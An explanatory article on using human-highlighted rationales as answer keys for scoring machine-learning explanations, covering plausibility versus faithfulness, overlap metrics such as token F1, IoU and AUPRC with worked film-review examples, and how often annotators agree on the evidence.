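# Human-annotated rationales as gold standards for evaluating model explanations

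## What are human rationales, and why are explanations scored against them?

A human rationale is the part of an input, such as a few phrases of a text or a region of an image, that a person marks as the evidence for a label. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to explain machine-learning models' decisions, often use human rationales as an answer key. They identify the words a model's decision seems to rest on, compare them with the words a person marked in the same text, and treat a close match as the sign of a good explanation.

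One film review in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of how text classifiers pick up misleading cues, complains that two of the actors "have never been able to act well", dismisses another as "a talentless pretty boy" and ends with "Rating: 4/10". A reader asked to justify the review's negative label would probably highlight the two insults, and might add the rating. An attribution method gave its highest score for the review, 0.869, to the "10" in "4/10". This seems odd to a human, since a rave that ends in 9/10 contains the same "10". A researcher who treats the reader's highlights as the correct answer will mark the explanation down.

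### The terms

A rationale is the part of an input marked as the evidence for a label or prediction. Human rationales usually come with the label that the annotator gave or saw before starting. A model rationale comes from the model or from an explanation method run on it. A gold rationale is a human rationale that researchers use as the correct answer when they score model rationales. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) notes that the name follows "gold label", the human label against which researchers check a classifier's output. The survey also covers rationales that annotators write in their own words, but researchers mostly compare model rationales with highlights, the parts of the input that annotators mark.

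An attribution method scores each part of the input for its importance to a model's prediction. Gradient methods compute how sharply the model's output would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's prediction for each, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores. With any of these methods, the highest-scoring words can be kept as a model rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, ran all three kinds on a classifier of film reviews and scored the results against human highlights. Their occlusion method hid five tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time,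 and their LIME method used 50 altered copies of each review.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues take both definitions from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation of the film review's classification could easily have one quality without the other. If the classifier did rely on the "10", an explanation that marks the "10" would be faithful even if it looked strange, while one that marks "talentless" would look sensible but misdescribe the classifier. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) gives an early warning about attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how strongly it draws on each word. These weights sometimes fall on the words a person would use to decide, but the paper cautions that this does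 not make them a faithful account of the model.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. For the 2019 paper, crowd workers saw the attention weights of two models for the same text and judged whether either was a sensible explanation and which they preferred. They were paid 61 cents for eight questions. Each new explanation method needs a new round of such questions, whereas a set of human rationales can be collected once and reused, and agreement with it has become the common measure of plausibility. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, defines plausibility as how well model rationales align with human annotations. Herrewijnen and colleagues found other papers that use the word for persuasiveness, usefulness and several other notions. Researchers test faithfulness on the model itself, usually by measuring how its prediction changes when they remove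 the marked words (comprehensiveness) or keep only those words (sufficiency).

### From training aid to answer key

The people who first collected highlights of this kind wanted better classifiers. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to learn from fewer labelled examples. Their classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative based on which of 17,744 types of word and punctuation mark each review contained. A label alone doesn't show which of these features justify it, so the learning algorithm needs many reviews to work that out. Zaidan and colleagues reasoned that annotators had already read each review and found the passages that supported its label, so they could mark those passages too.

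One of the three authors used an HTML editor to bold the telling phrases in 1,800 reviews, on average between eight and nine per review. For each phrase, the team made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original, reasoning that the copy had lost real evidence. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

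Gaps in the highlighting did little harm to this project. The team asked annotators to highlight enough to give "convincing support" for the label, and told them, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Annotators could skim a plot summary even at the risk of missing something. When the team used highlights for only half of the 1,600 reviews, accuracy still reached 91.7%. The team suspected that lazy annotators would be better to hire because they would work faster and mark the most noticeable phrases, but the experiments could not test whether those phrases are the most useful for training a classifier. Zaidan and colleagues described highlighting as a noisy process that reflects the annotator's own decision "imperfectly and incompletely", partly because of limited patience, sloppiness and bias. A year later, in *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) built a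 statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight, still with the aim of training a better classifier.

Explanation became the main concern about a decade later. Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *From outputs to insights*, surveyed the field from 2007 to 2023 and found that papers before 2016 presented collections of rationales for models to learn from. They trace the later line of work to a 2016 paper by Lei and colleagues, who trained two models together, one to pick words out of a text and another to predict the label from those words alone. The picked words were meant to explain the prediction. Once models produced their own rationales, researchers needed a way to judge them, and the older human highlights were already available.

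*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a standard procedure. It is a benchmark, a shared set of data and measures for comparing methods. It combines seven datasets in which people had marked evidence, including the film reviews, claims to check against source texts, reports of medical trials and questions about short passages. Its agreement measures score explanations against the human marks, and separate measures assess faithfulness.

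DeYoung and colleagues saw that the change of purpose mattered for the film reviews. The original annotators had not been told to mark everything, so the team hired new ones to mark all the evidence in part of the collection. Brinner and Zarrieß found that 7.2% of words are highlighted in the original marks and 31.4% in the new ones. DeYoung and colleagues also wrote that agreement with human highlights assesses plausibility and does not establish whether the model relied on those words, and they declined to privilege any one measure when ranking models.

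Researchers also use human rationales to evaluate explanations of large language models. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) propose an attribution method that needs only a system's past inputs and outputs, so it suits commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano sort film reviews by sentiment and compared their explanations with human annotations that they call ground truth. The explanations scored 0.72 on a scale where random scores earn about 0.50. In a similar test on Indian court rulings, they compared four attribution methods with the passages that annotators had found important to the judgment. They note in a footnote that quality here means only alignment with the judgement of law students, "not necessarily" better explanations.

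Other teams still collect new highlights for this purpose. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies what happens to language models when some attention layers are removed. Four annotators each marked eight examples from every dataset. Three of the eight were the same for everyone, giving 23 different examples per dataset. The study used these highlights to score the plausibility of attributions before and after the layers were removed. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) measures plausibility as the overlap between extracted words and "groundtruth" rationales for tweets. It also reports a separate study in which people judged whether the extracted words helped them assign a label.

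### Why the comparison seems natural

People read the reviews and decide which are negative, and a classifier is right when it agrees with them. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) describe the gold-standard approach as treating a rationale as an additional label, collected along with the label for the whole document. The person who called a review negative presumably knows why, and Carton, Rathore and Tan observe that since people supply the labels, it makes intuitive sense to treat their rationales as authoritative too.

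Human rationales are also practical to use. Zaidan and colleagues found that three of four annotators took only about twice as long to label a review and highlight the evidence as to label it alone, because most of the work is reading the review. There is also rarely another gold standard to score explanations against. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that faithfulness is hard to determine because we don't know how a black-box model actually gets from input to output. It is much easier to count the words that two highlights share.

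Developers also want to know whether a model decides for reasons that people would accept. Comparing its rationales with human ones could expose shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but that people would not accept as reasons for it. For instance, a classifier might learn that reviews mentioning a certain director tend to be negative. If its rationales repeatedly mark the director's name while human rationales mark the criticism, the low agreement is a warning that the model may be using a shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work that interprets low agreement this way.

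### What the comparison assumes

A human rationale can serve as the correct answer only if people agree on the evidence. One person marked all 1,800 reviews behind the 2007 training experiments, so scoring an explanation against those marks assumes that any competent reader would have chosen the same ones. Suppose one reader of the film review above highlights the remark about acting and another highlights "talentless pretty boy". An explanation that marks only the remark about acting would score well against the first reader and badly against the second.

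Annotators also have to mark all of the evidence. A rationale is exhaustive when its annotators were told to do this. Scoring usually counts every unmarked word as irrelevant, so if an annotator stops after two good phrases and the explanation includes a third, equally good one, the third counts as an error.

The comparison also assumes that the model uses the same evidence as the person. Someone who has read a review can check its label, because the label describes the review, but an explanation of a prediction describes the model. The reader who highlighted the insults knows how the review affected her, but she can't see how the classifier made its prediction. Her highlights can therefore check the explanation only if the classifier predicted "negative" because of the same words. In the 2007 experiments, the highlights were used in training to steer the classifier towards what people had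 noticed. When explanations are scored against highlights, the model is simply assumed to rely on the same evidence, often without ever having been trained on human rationales.

Finally, scoring explanations against human rationales assumes that any mismatch is the explanation's fault. When an attribution method marks the "10" and the reader does not, the method may have misreported the classifier. But the classifier may also have used the "10", as the method reported, or the reader may have missed something she would have accepted as evidence on a second look. The overlap score is equally low in each case, and a researcher who uses it to rank attribution methods attributes the whole loss to the method. Papers often describe their results in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes a "striking gap" in the ERASER results, where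 methods that do well on tests of the model itself "often fail to identify" the tokens that people annotate as evidence. The same passage says that a human rationale alone cannot supply a controlled ground truth for what a model relies on, and recommends a different check, in which researchers plant a known shortcut and confirm that the model uses it.

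## How is the match between a model's highlights and a person's scored?

A model rationale and a human rationale rarely contain exactly the same words, so researchers need to give partial credit. DeYoung and colleagues thought exact matching was probably too harsh for ERASER, because one extra word breaks an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They proposed three more forgiving scores: token F1, IOU-F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. These are still the usual choices. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, computes the same three.

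A made-up sentence from a positive film review illustrates the scoring: "The plot drags but the lead actress is absolutely superb." Person A highlights "absolutely superb", person B highlights "lead actress is absolutely superb", and the model highlights only "superb". Most readers would say A and B had the same reason in mind.

### Counting shared words

Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked. Recall is the share of the person's words that the model rationale also contains. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high:

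- precision = shared words ÷ words in the model rationale
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the human rationale
- token F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model marked only "superb", which A also marked, so its precision against A is 1. It found one of A's two words, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. B marked five words, including "superb", so precision against B is also 1, but recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33.

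Intersection-over-union (IoU) comes from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare regions of an image. For text, it is the number of words in both the model's and the person's highlights divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Comparison | Words in both | Words in either | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and A | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Model and B | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
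| A and B | 2 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

The model's F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when B's highlight replaces A's as the gold rationale. These are the highest scores a one-word highlight can get against A's two words and B's five. The two people also agree less with each other than the model agrees with A, although B's highlight differs from A's only by adding the words naming who is superb.

For any one text, F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank explanations of the same text in the same order. F1 is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1.

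Results for a whole collection also depend on how researchers average them. ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations, offers two methods. Macro averaging, its default, computes F1 for each text and takes the mean, so a one-line review counts as much as a long one. Micro averaging adds up the word counts from all the texts and computes one F1 from the totals, so texts with long highlights dominate. Suppose a collection consists of the sentence above, with A's highlight as gold, and a long review in which the person and the model each marked 100 words and agreed on 20. The macro average is 0.43 and the micro average is 0.21.

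### Counting matched phrases

IOU-F1 counts spans (unbroken runs of words) instead of single words. In DeYoung and colleagues' definition, a span in the model rationale is a match if its IoU with any human span is more than 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's spans that have a match, recall is the share of the human spans that have one, and F1 combines them as before. Small differences at the edges of a phrase therefore don't lower the score. For example, "Actress is absolutely superb" has an IoU of 0.8 with B's highlight, so it would count as a complete match. The 0.5 threshold also ensures that no span has more than one match, because two separate spans can't each cover more than half of a third.

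The threshold is less helpful for A and B. Their IoU is 0.40, which is below the threshold, so their IOU-F1 is 0, the same as if A had highlighted "absolutely superb" and B had highlighted "the plot drags".

The model and A have an IoU of exactly 0.50. By DeYoung and colleagues' wording, a match needs "more than" 0.5, so this isn't a match and the IOU-F1 is 0. If a program also accepts exactly 0.5, the IOU-F1 is 1. *EvalxNLP* requires an overlap above 50%, and so does *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025), a paper on models that identify what a user is asking for. But Hugging Face's *compute score*, a script that checks extracted spans of text against correct answers, accepts an overlap equal to its threshold. A survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues gives "a really nice film" and "really nice" as an example of more than 50% overlap, but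 two shared words out of four is exactly 50%. Such ties will come up often when highlights are only a few words long, so papers need to state which rule their code applies.

Scoring spans instead of words can reverse a comparison between models. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of Lei and colleagues' word-picking model, one on labels alone and the other on labels and human rationales. On film reviews, the labels-only version had the higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but a much lower IOU-F1 (0.012 against 0.124). It probably picked scattered words, many of them inside people's highlights, that seldom formed a phrase long enough to match a highlighted span.

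*Disagreeing Rationales* contains a similar case. It compares two versions of a hate speech classifier on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. One version learned from the words that most annotators had highlighted, and the other from the words that any annotator had highlighted. Their token F1 scores were close, at 0.504 and 0.534, but their IOU-F1 scores were 0.141 and 0.495. The paper's appendix defines IOU-F1 as 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), which equals token F1 for a single text. Since the two sets of scores differ so much, the published IOU-F1 figures were presumably calculated with a threshold. Anyone who reimplemented the score from the appendix would get different numbers.

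One remedy is to drop the threshold. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) scores each span by its IoU with its best match and averages these scores. A and B would then score 0.40 instead of 0, and it would no longer matter whether a tie counts as a match.

### Scoring graded importance

Attribution scores don't determine which words belong in the rationale. Suppose a method gives "superb" 0.9, "drags" 0.6, "absolutely" 0.5, "actress" 0.3 and "plot" 0.2, followed by "lead", "but", "is" and both uses of "the" with lower scores.

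The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) compares the model's ranking of words with a human highlight without fixing a cut-off. Precision and recall are computed for the top word, then the top two, and so on down the ranking. The score is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It reaches 1 when every word the person marked ranks above every word they left unmarked.

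Against A, the top word, "superb", gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Adding "drags" cuts precision to 0.5 and leaves recall unchanged. Adding "absolutely" raises recall to 1 and precision to 0.67. A common way to calculate the area under the curve is to average the precision at each marked word, here 1 and 0.67, which gives 0.83. The same method gives 0.74 against B. Brinner and Zarrieß used this kind of average, called mean average precision, in their study of input masks. ferret instead joins the points on the curve with straight lines, which would give 0.79 for A.

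AUPRC depends only on how the method ranks the words. It would be the same if the method had given "superb" a score of 0.99 and every other word a score near zero, as long as the ranking didn't change.

The ranking of words can depend on how evidence against a label is handled. "Drags" is evidence against a positive label, so some attribution methods would give it a negative number, while others give only the strength of a word's influence. ferret has an option that sets negative numbers to zero before scoring. If "drags" falls to the bottom of the ranking, A's two words rank highest and the AUPRC rises from 0.83 to 1, even though the classifier and A's highlight are unchanged.

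AUPRC also reversed the ranking of the two hate speech classifiers. The version trained on the words that any annotator had highlighted scored higher on token F1 and much higher on IOU-F1, but its AUPRC was 0.239, against 0.745 for the other version. Part of this gap may arise because the paper computed AUPRC against a different reference, graded human rationales that keep the differences between annotators. Still, a researcher who reported only one of these scores could have named either version as the more plausible, depending on the score. *Disagreeing Rationales* concludes that such scores may capture different patterns and are not directly interchangeable.

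### Turning graded scores into highlights

Token F1 and IoU need a definite set of words, so researchers who use them with graded scores have to cut the ranking somewhere. They can keep a fixed number of top words (top k), every word that scores above a threshold, or as many top words as the person marked. The next table applies different cuts to the ranking above and also gives the average F1 for the same number of words picked at random.

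| Words kept | F1 with A | Random, A | F1 with B | Random, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "superb" | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2: adds "drags" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3: adds "absolutely" | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5: adds "actress", "plot" | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10: the whole sentence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The same importance scores get an F1 between 0.33 and 0.80 against A, depending on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.45 keeps three words instead of two and raises the F1 from 0.50 to 0.80. Against B, highlighting the entire sentence gets the best score in the table, even though it doesn't show which words mattered to the model.

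The number of words to keep, k, is usually based on how much people marked. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* keeps the five highest-scoring words because its reference explanations are typically four or five words long. When DeYoung and colleagues had to cut graded scores for their tests of faithfulness, they used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. An average suits some texts better than others. For example, if k is five, no explanation can score above 0.57 against A, who marked two words.

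Taking the highlight length for each text from its human rationale avoids this problem. Precision and recall are then equal, and no method gains by guessing the right length. Brinner and Zarrieß report scores of this kind in their paper on self-training. However, this gives the method part of the answer it is scored against. Someone who uses the method on a new text has no human highlight to take a length from, and may see a worse match than the published score suggests. Brinner and Zarrieß also report scores averaged over 19 different lengths, so that a result doesn't depend on one favorable length.

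Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer not to apply a threshold to the scores. If "okay" scores 0.4 and "fine" scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 turns them into 0 and 1 and hides that "okay" had some relevance. They recommend an area-under-the-curve measure when the model's scores are graded and the human highlights are binary. When both are graded, they suggest rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings and gives more weight to agreement near the top.

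### What random highlights would score

A score means little until we know what a worthless explanation would get. If a text has n words, the person marked h of them and a program marks k at random, the two will share k × h ÷ n words on average. The average F1 is therefore:

random F1 = 2 × k × h ÷ (n × (k + h))

This formula gives the "random" columns in the table above. The F1 for "superb" is 0.67 against A, five times the random level, and 0.33 against B, twice the random level. The two-word rationale of "superb" and "drags" does no better against B than two words picked at random.

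When the random rationale is as long as the human one, the formula reduces to h ÷ n, the share of the text that the person marked. Annotators who mark more text therefore raise the score of every method, including useless ones. If we treat each set of film reviews as one long text, a random rationale as long as the human one would score about 0.07 against the original marks and 0.31 against the exhaustive ones that DeYoung and colleagues collected. Highlighting every word would score about 0.13 against the original marks and 0.48 against the exhaustive ones.

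AUPRC also has a random level, which DeYoung and colleagues measured by giving every word a random score and averaging ten runs. It ranged from 0.014 on reports of medical trials to 0.594 on CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions. They also tested attention weights, LIME and gradients. Attention weights scored 0.506 on the medical reports, about 36 times the random level, while LIME's higher score of 0.544 on CoS-E was below random. When the task was to check claims against source texts, attention weights and gradients both scored slightly below random.

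The average AUPRC of a random ordering depends on the text's length as well as the share of words that people marked. It is close to that share in long texts, such as the medical reports (4,761 tokens on average), but higher in short ones, such as the CoS-E questions (28 tokens on average), because one marked word ranked at the top by chance makes a large difference. A random ordering of the ten words in the example would score 0.37 on average against A, who marked 20% of them, and 0.61 against B, who marked half. The attribution method's 0.83 against A is therefore a good result, and its 0.74 against B is a modest one. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance, but researchers use them mainly to compare annotators with each other.

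### What word overlap misses

Suppose the review continues, "Her performance is brilliant." If a person highlights "absolutely superb" and the model rationale is "brilliant", every score described so far is 0, even though both praise the same performance. The scores would also be 0 if "superb" appeared again later in the review and the model rationale were only that second occurrence. Herrewijnen and colleagues give an example in which a person highlights "a well-written novel" and the model rationale is "an engaging book", both as evidence that a review is about a book.

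Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) warn in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* that overlap scores can also be unreasonably high when two rationales use similar words but differ in meaning. If a review calls a film "hardly superb", the rationales "hardly superb" and "superb" have an IoU of 0.5, but a reader who saw only "superb" would draw the wrong conclusion about the film.

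In their survey, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest borrowing measures from research on text generation. ROUGE counts the words and short phrases that two passages share, wherever they occur, so it would give credit for the repeated "superb". BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words, so it can also give credit for "brilliant". They recommend ignoring position only when it doesn't matter to the task. They give the example "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie", in which a rationale for the negative label needs the second "great" and not the first. Accepting "brilliant" in place of "superb" is reasonable when judging whether two rationales give the same reason, but when the aim is to explain a classifier, it hides which of the two words the classifier responded to.

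Schlegel and colleagues would go further and train a new measure on people's judgements of explanations to predict how plausible or useful people would find a new explanation. The trained measure could, as they acknowledge, pick up misleading patterns of its own, while word overlap is at least easy to interpret.

The score can also drop when the model and the annotators highlight units of different sizes. If annotators had to mark whole sentences, their highlight would cover all ten words of the example. The model's "superb" would then have an F1 of 0.18 and an IoU of 0.10, although it lies inside the sentence they chose. Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against comparing word-level rationales with sentence-level ones. In ERASER, a system that selects whole sentences had a token F1 of 0.812 on the claim-checking data, where the human evidence consists of sentences, and 0.145 on the film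 reviews, where people marked shorter spans. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the units may explain only part of this drop. Researchers can convert both rationales to sentences before scoring them, but the score then no longer shows which words matched.

How to read the scores also depends on how much of the evidence the annotators and the explanation method each tried to mark. If the annotators marked all of it and the method returns only its three best sentences, recall will be low however good those sentences are. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend relying on precision here. They recommend recall when the annotators stopped early and the method marks everything relevant, since recall ignores the extra words. If neither is exhaustive, they expect both scores to be lower and harder to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues note that, in their benchmark, recall directly measures whether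 a model's rationale covers the evidence only on the datasets with exhaustive human rationales.

Precision and recall are each easy to inflate when reported alone. The one-word rationale "superb" has perfect precision against both A and B, and a rationale containing the entire text always has perfect recall. A paper that follows the survey's advice should therefore also report how long the rationales are.

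Herrewijnen and colleagues found no unified way to calculate agreement between rationales and called for clear, uniform measures. Two years later, *Disagreeing Rationales* advised researchers to choose a measure that suits the task and to check it with experts in the subject.

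## How often do two people highlight the same words?

In the ten-word example, "The plot drags but the lead actress is absolutely superb", person A highlights the last two words and person B the last five. Both marked "absolutely" and "superb", and neither marked anything in the first half, so they agreed on seven of the ten words, a raw agreement of 70%. Two people who highlighted at random would also agree about many words, so 70% is less impressive than it sounds.

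### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two annotators with the agreement they would reach by luck. A marks 20% of the words and B marks 50%. If they chose independently, both would mark a given word 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and both would leave it unmarked 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). Luck alone would therefore make them agree about half the words:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

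Identical highlights have a kappa of 1. A kappa of 0 means that people agreed no more than they would by chance, and a negative kappa means that they agreed less than that.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped some texts. It counts disagreements, and A and B disagree about 0.3 of the words. To find how much disagreement to expect by chance, alpha pools their 20 decisions, 7 to mark a word and 13 to leave it. Two decisions picked at random from this pool differ with a probability of 2 × 7 × 13 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.479:

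alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement = 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.479 = 0.37

Alpha is a little lower than kappa here because it pools A's and B's decisions, which penalizes them for the large difference in how much they mark.

Correcting for chance matters most in long texts with few marked words. Suppose two people each mark 20 words of a 1,000-word review and have none in common. Their raw agreement is 96%, because both left the same 960 words unmarked, but their kappa is −0.02. If they had 10 marked words in common, raw agreement would rise only to 98%, while kappa would rise to 0.49.

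Kappa also depends on the length of the text. If A and B's sentence were followed by 990 words that neither of them marked, their kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.57, although their highlights hadn't changed. Their token F1 would stay at 0.57, because F1 ignores words that nobody marked. Kappa approaches F1 as the number of those words grows, so a kappa from one-line posts isn't quite comparable to one from court judgments.

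### What the published figures compare

Most figures in the table below come from three papers. DeYoung and colleagues checked agreement for six of ERASER's seven datasets. *Disagreeing Rationales* covers HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a collection of about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) had two people highlight words in sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and in ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) to test a new explanation method. The lowest figure comes from Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023). In *From Dissonance to Insights*, they asked two specialists in human rights law to highlight the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

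| Dataset | Unit marked | Annotators | Agreement | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | Sentences | 2 | kappa 0.85 | Existing rationales | DeYoung and colleagues |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | Words | 2 | alpha 0.84 | Each other | Mihaila |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Words | 3 | kappa 0.74 | Majority vote | DeYoung and colleagues |
| MultiRC (questions about passages) | Sentences | 2 | kappa 0.73 | Existing rationales | DeYoung and colleagues |
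| Film reviews | Phrases | 2 | kappa 0.71 | Majority vote | DeYoung and colleagues |
| CoLA (grammar) | Words | 2 | alpha 0.64 | Each other | Mihaila |
| HateBRXplain (offensive comments) | Words | 2 | alpha 0.62 | Each other | *Disagreeing Rationales* |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | Words | 2 | kappa 0.62 | Existing rationales | DeYoung and colleagues |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Passages | 3 | kappa 0.62 | Majority vote | DeYoung and colleagues |
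| HateXplain (hate speech) | Words | 2–3 | alpha 0.49 | Each other | *Disagreeing Rationales* |
| RAVE (human rights cases) | Words | 2 | kappa 0.24 | Each other | Xu and colleagues |

DeYoung and colleagues describe agreement on their datasets as substantial or better, but none of their six figures is a direct comparison between two annotators. For three datasets, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks, which raises the score. If three people each flipped a coin for every word, they would have a kappa of 0 with one another but 0.5 with their own majority vote.

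The film reviews had only two annotators, so a word presumably needed marks from both to win the vote. Each annotator would then have marked every winning word, which fits the reported recall of 0.989. Scored against the words they both marked, A and B would average a kappa of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.79, instead of the 0.40 and 0.57 they get when scored against each other. The published figures for the film reviews are almost the same, at 0.712 and 0.799. If this reading is right, the reported precision of 0.693 means the two annotators had an F1 of about 0.69 at most with each other.

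Members of the ERASER team annotated samples from FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E and compared their marks with the existing rationales. The FEVER sample contained only 24 documents. Doctors marked the evidence in the reports of medical trials. The team expected high agreement because of the doctors' expertise, but did not collect a second set of annotations to check.

Herrewijnen and colleagues found that, across the literature, agreement on rationales is often low and varies between annotators and tasks, though it is usually above a random baseline.

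### Agreeing on the label but not the evidence

A and B would both call their review positive, so they agree perfectly on the label, but their kappa for the highlights is 0.40. Published results often show a similar gap. On HateBRXplain, alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales. Sullivan and colleagues (2022) found a wider gap, with near-unanimous labels and a rationale alpha of around 0.3.

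HateXplain seems to be an exception, since *Disagreeing Rationales* gives it an alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales. Mihaila lists 0.46 for HateXplain, next to the alphas for highlights on SST-2 and CoLA. That number comes from the dataset's original paper, *HateXplain*, where Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) report it while describing how three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They call it much higher than the agreement on other hate speech datasets, and the datasets they cite have no rationales, so the 0.46 is almost certainly agreement on labels. The 0.49 is therefore the better figure for the highlights.

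Even so, HateXplain doesn't show that people agree more readily on evidence than on labels, because its two alphas come from different sets of posts and partly different people. Mathew and colleagues collected highlights only for posts that most annotators had called hateful or offensive, which removed many of the posts that people found hardest to classify. They also couldn't always get the person who had labelled a post to highlight it.

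### Legal experts

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) tested five legal experts, a law professor and his students, on 56 judgments of the Supreme Court of India. The team removed the final decision from each judgment, and each expert separately predicted it and marked the sentences that explained the prediction. The experts predicted between 89% and 98% of the decisions correctly. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.82 for their predictions.

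Their explanations differed much more in scope. Three of the experts reasoned holistically, covering both the applicable law and procedural matters such as whether the lower court had jurisdiction. These three differed mainly in whether they marked sentences stating the facts. The other two often marked only the bare minimum that led to the decision.

Malik and colleagues compared the explanations using several measures of text overlap, none of which corrects for chance. (*PROSLEX*, a 2026 dataset for predicting which Indian statutes apply to a case, also uses such a measure, the longest common sequence of words in two legal experts' explanations.) One of Malik and colleagues' measures divides the shared text by the length of the shorter explanation. It reached 0.91 for Expert 2, who gave bare-minimum explanations, and Expert 4, who gave holistic ones. This is presumably because Expert 2's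 explanations were almost entirely contained in Expert 4's. All of A's highlight likewise lies inside B's, so this measure would give them a perfect 1.

The two specialists in Xu and colleagues' study disagreed more. They read the facts of 40 cases and learned which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant had accused the state of violating. For each article, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the facts that affected their prediction, giving 76 case-article pairs. The cases averaged 2,764 words, and the two specialists highlighted an average of 485 and 373 words per pair. Their mean kappa was 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56. If each specialist highlighted their average number of words in a case of average length, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 80% of the words.

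Xu and colleagues looked for case features associated with low agreement. Both experts had complained that they weren't told enough about the allegations, and the results support that complaint. The court's database often leaves out secondary allegations. The team had restored these by hand but hadn't told the experts which allegations were secondary. Mean kappa was 0.09 for the restored allegations and 0.28 for the rest. Agreement was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, with a mean kappa of 0.15 against 0.26 for other articles. Article 6 has many parts, and the experts didn't know which one the applicant had relied on, so they may have been highlighting evidence for different questions.

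Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs, though the correlation was weak (−0.27). The team expected less agreement on cases that had split the judges, but found more (0.34 against 0.22), and suggested that the law had since become settled. They also report more agreement on the evidence when the experts predicted different outcomes, but the paper's coding rule for this variable contradicts the variable's name, so the direction of the result is uncertain. All these comparisons come from two people and 40 cases.

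### Why people mark different words

A low kappa alone doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Careless annotators miss things and click on the wrong words, and their mistakes mostly differ from one text to the next. Asking for highlights may reduce carelessness. *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016) collected over 10,000 judgments from crowd workers on whether web pages answered a search query, and found that asking for a rationale made the judgments more reliable. But checks on labelling don't guarantee careful highlighting. Mathew and colleagues put 621 crowd workers through a pilot and kept 253, but the pilot tested only whether they could classify posts and identify the groups targeted. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for disagreement on the human rights cases, since Xu and colleagues worked closely with their two experts and expected little carelessness from them.

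People can also mark different amounts of text, as A and B did. One highlight then lies mostly inside the other, so the overlap divided by the length of the shorter highlight is close to 1. Clearer instructions about how much to mark may reduce the difference.

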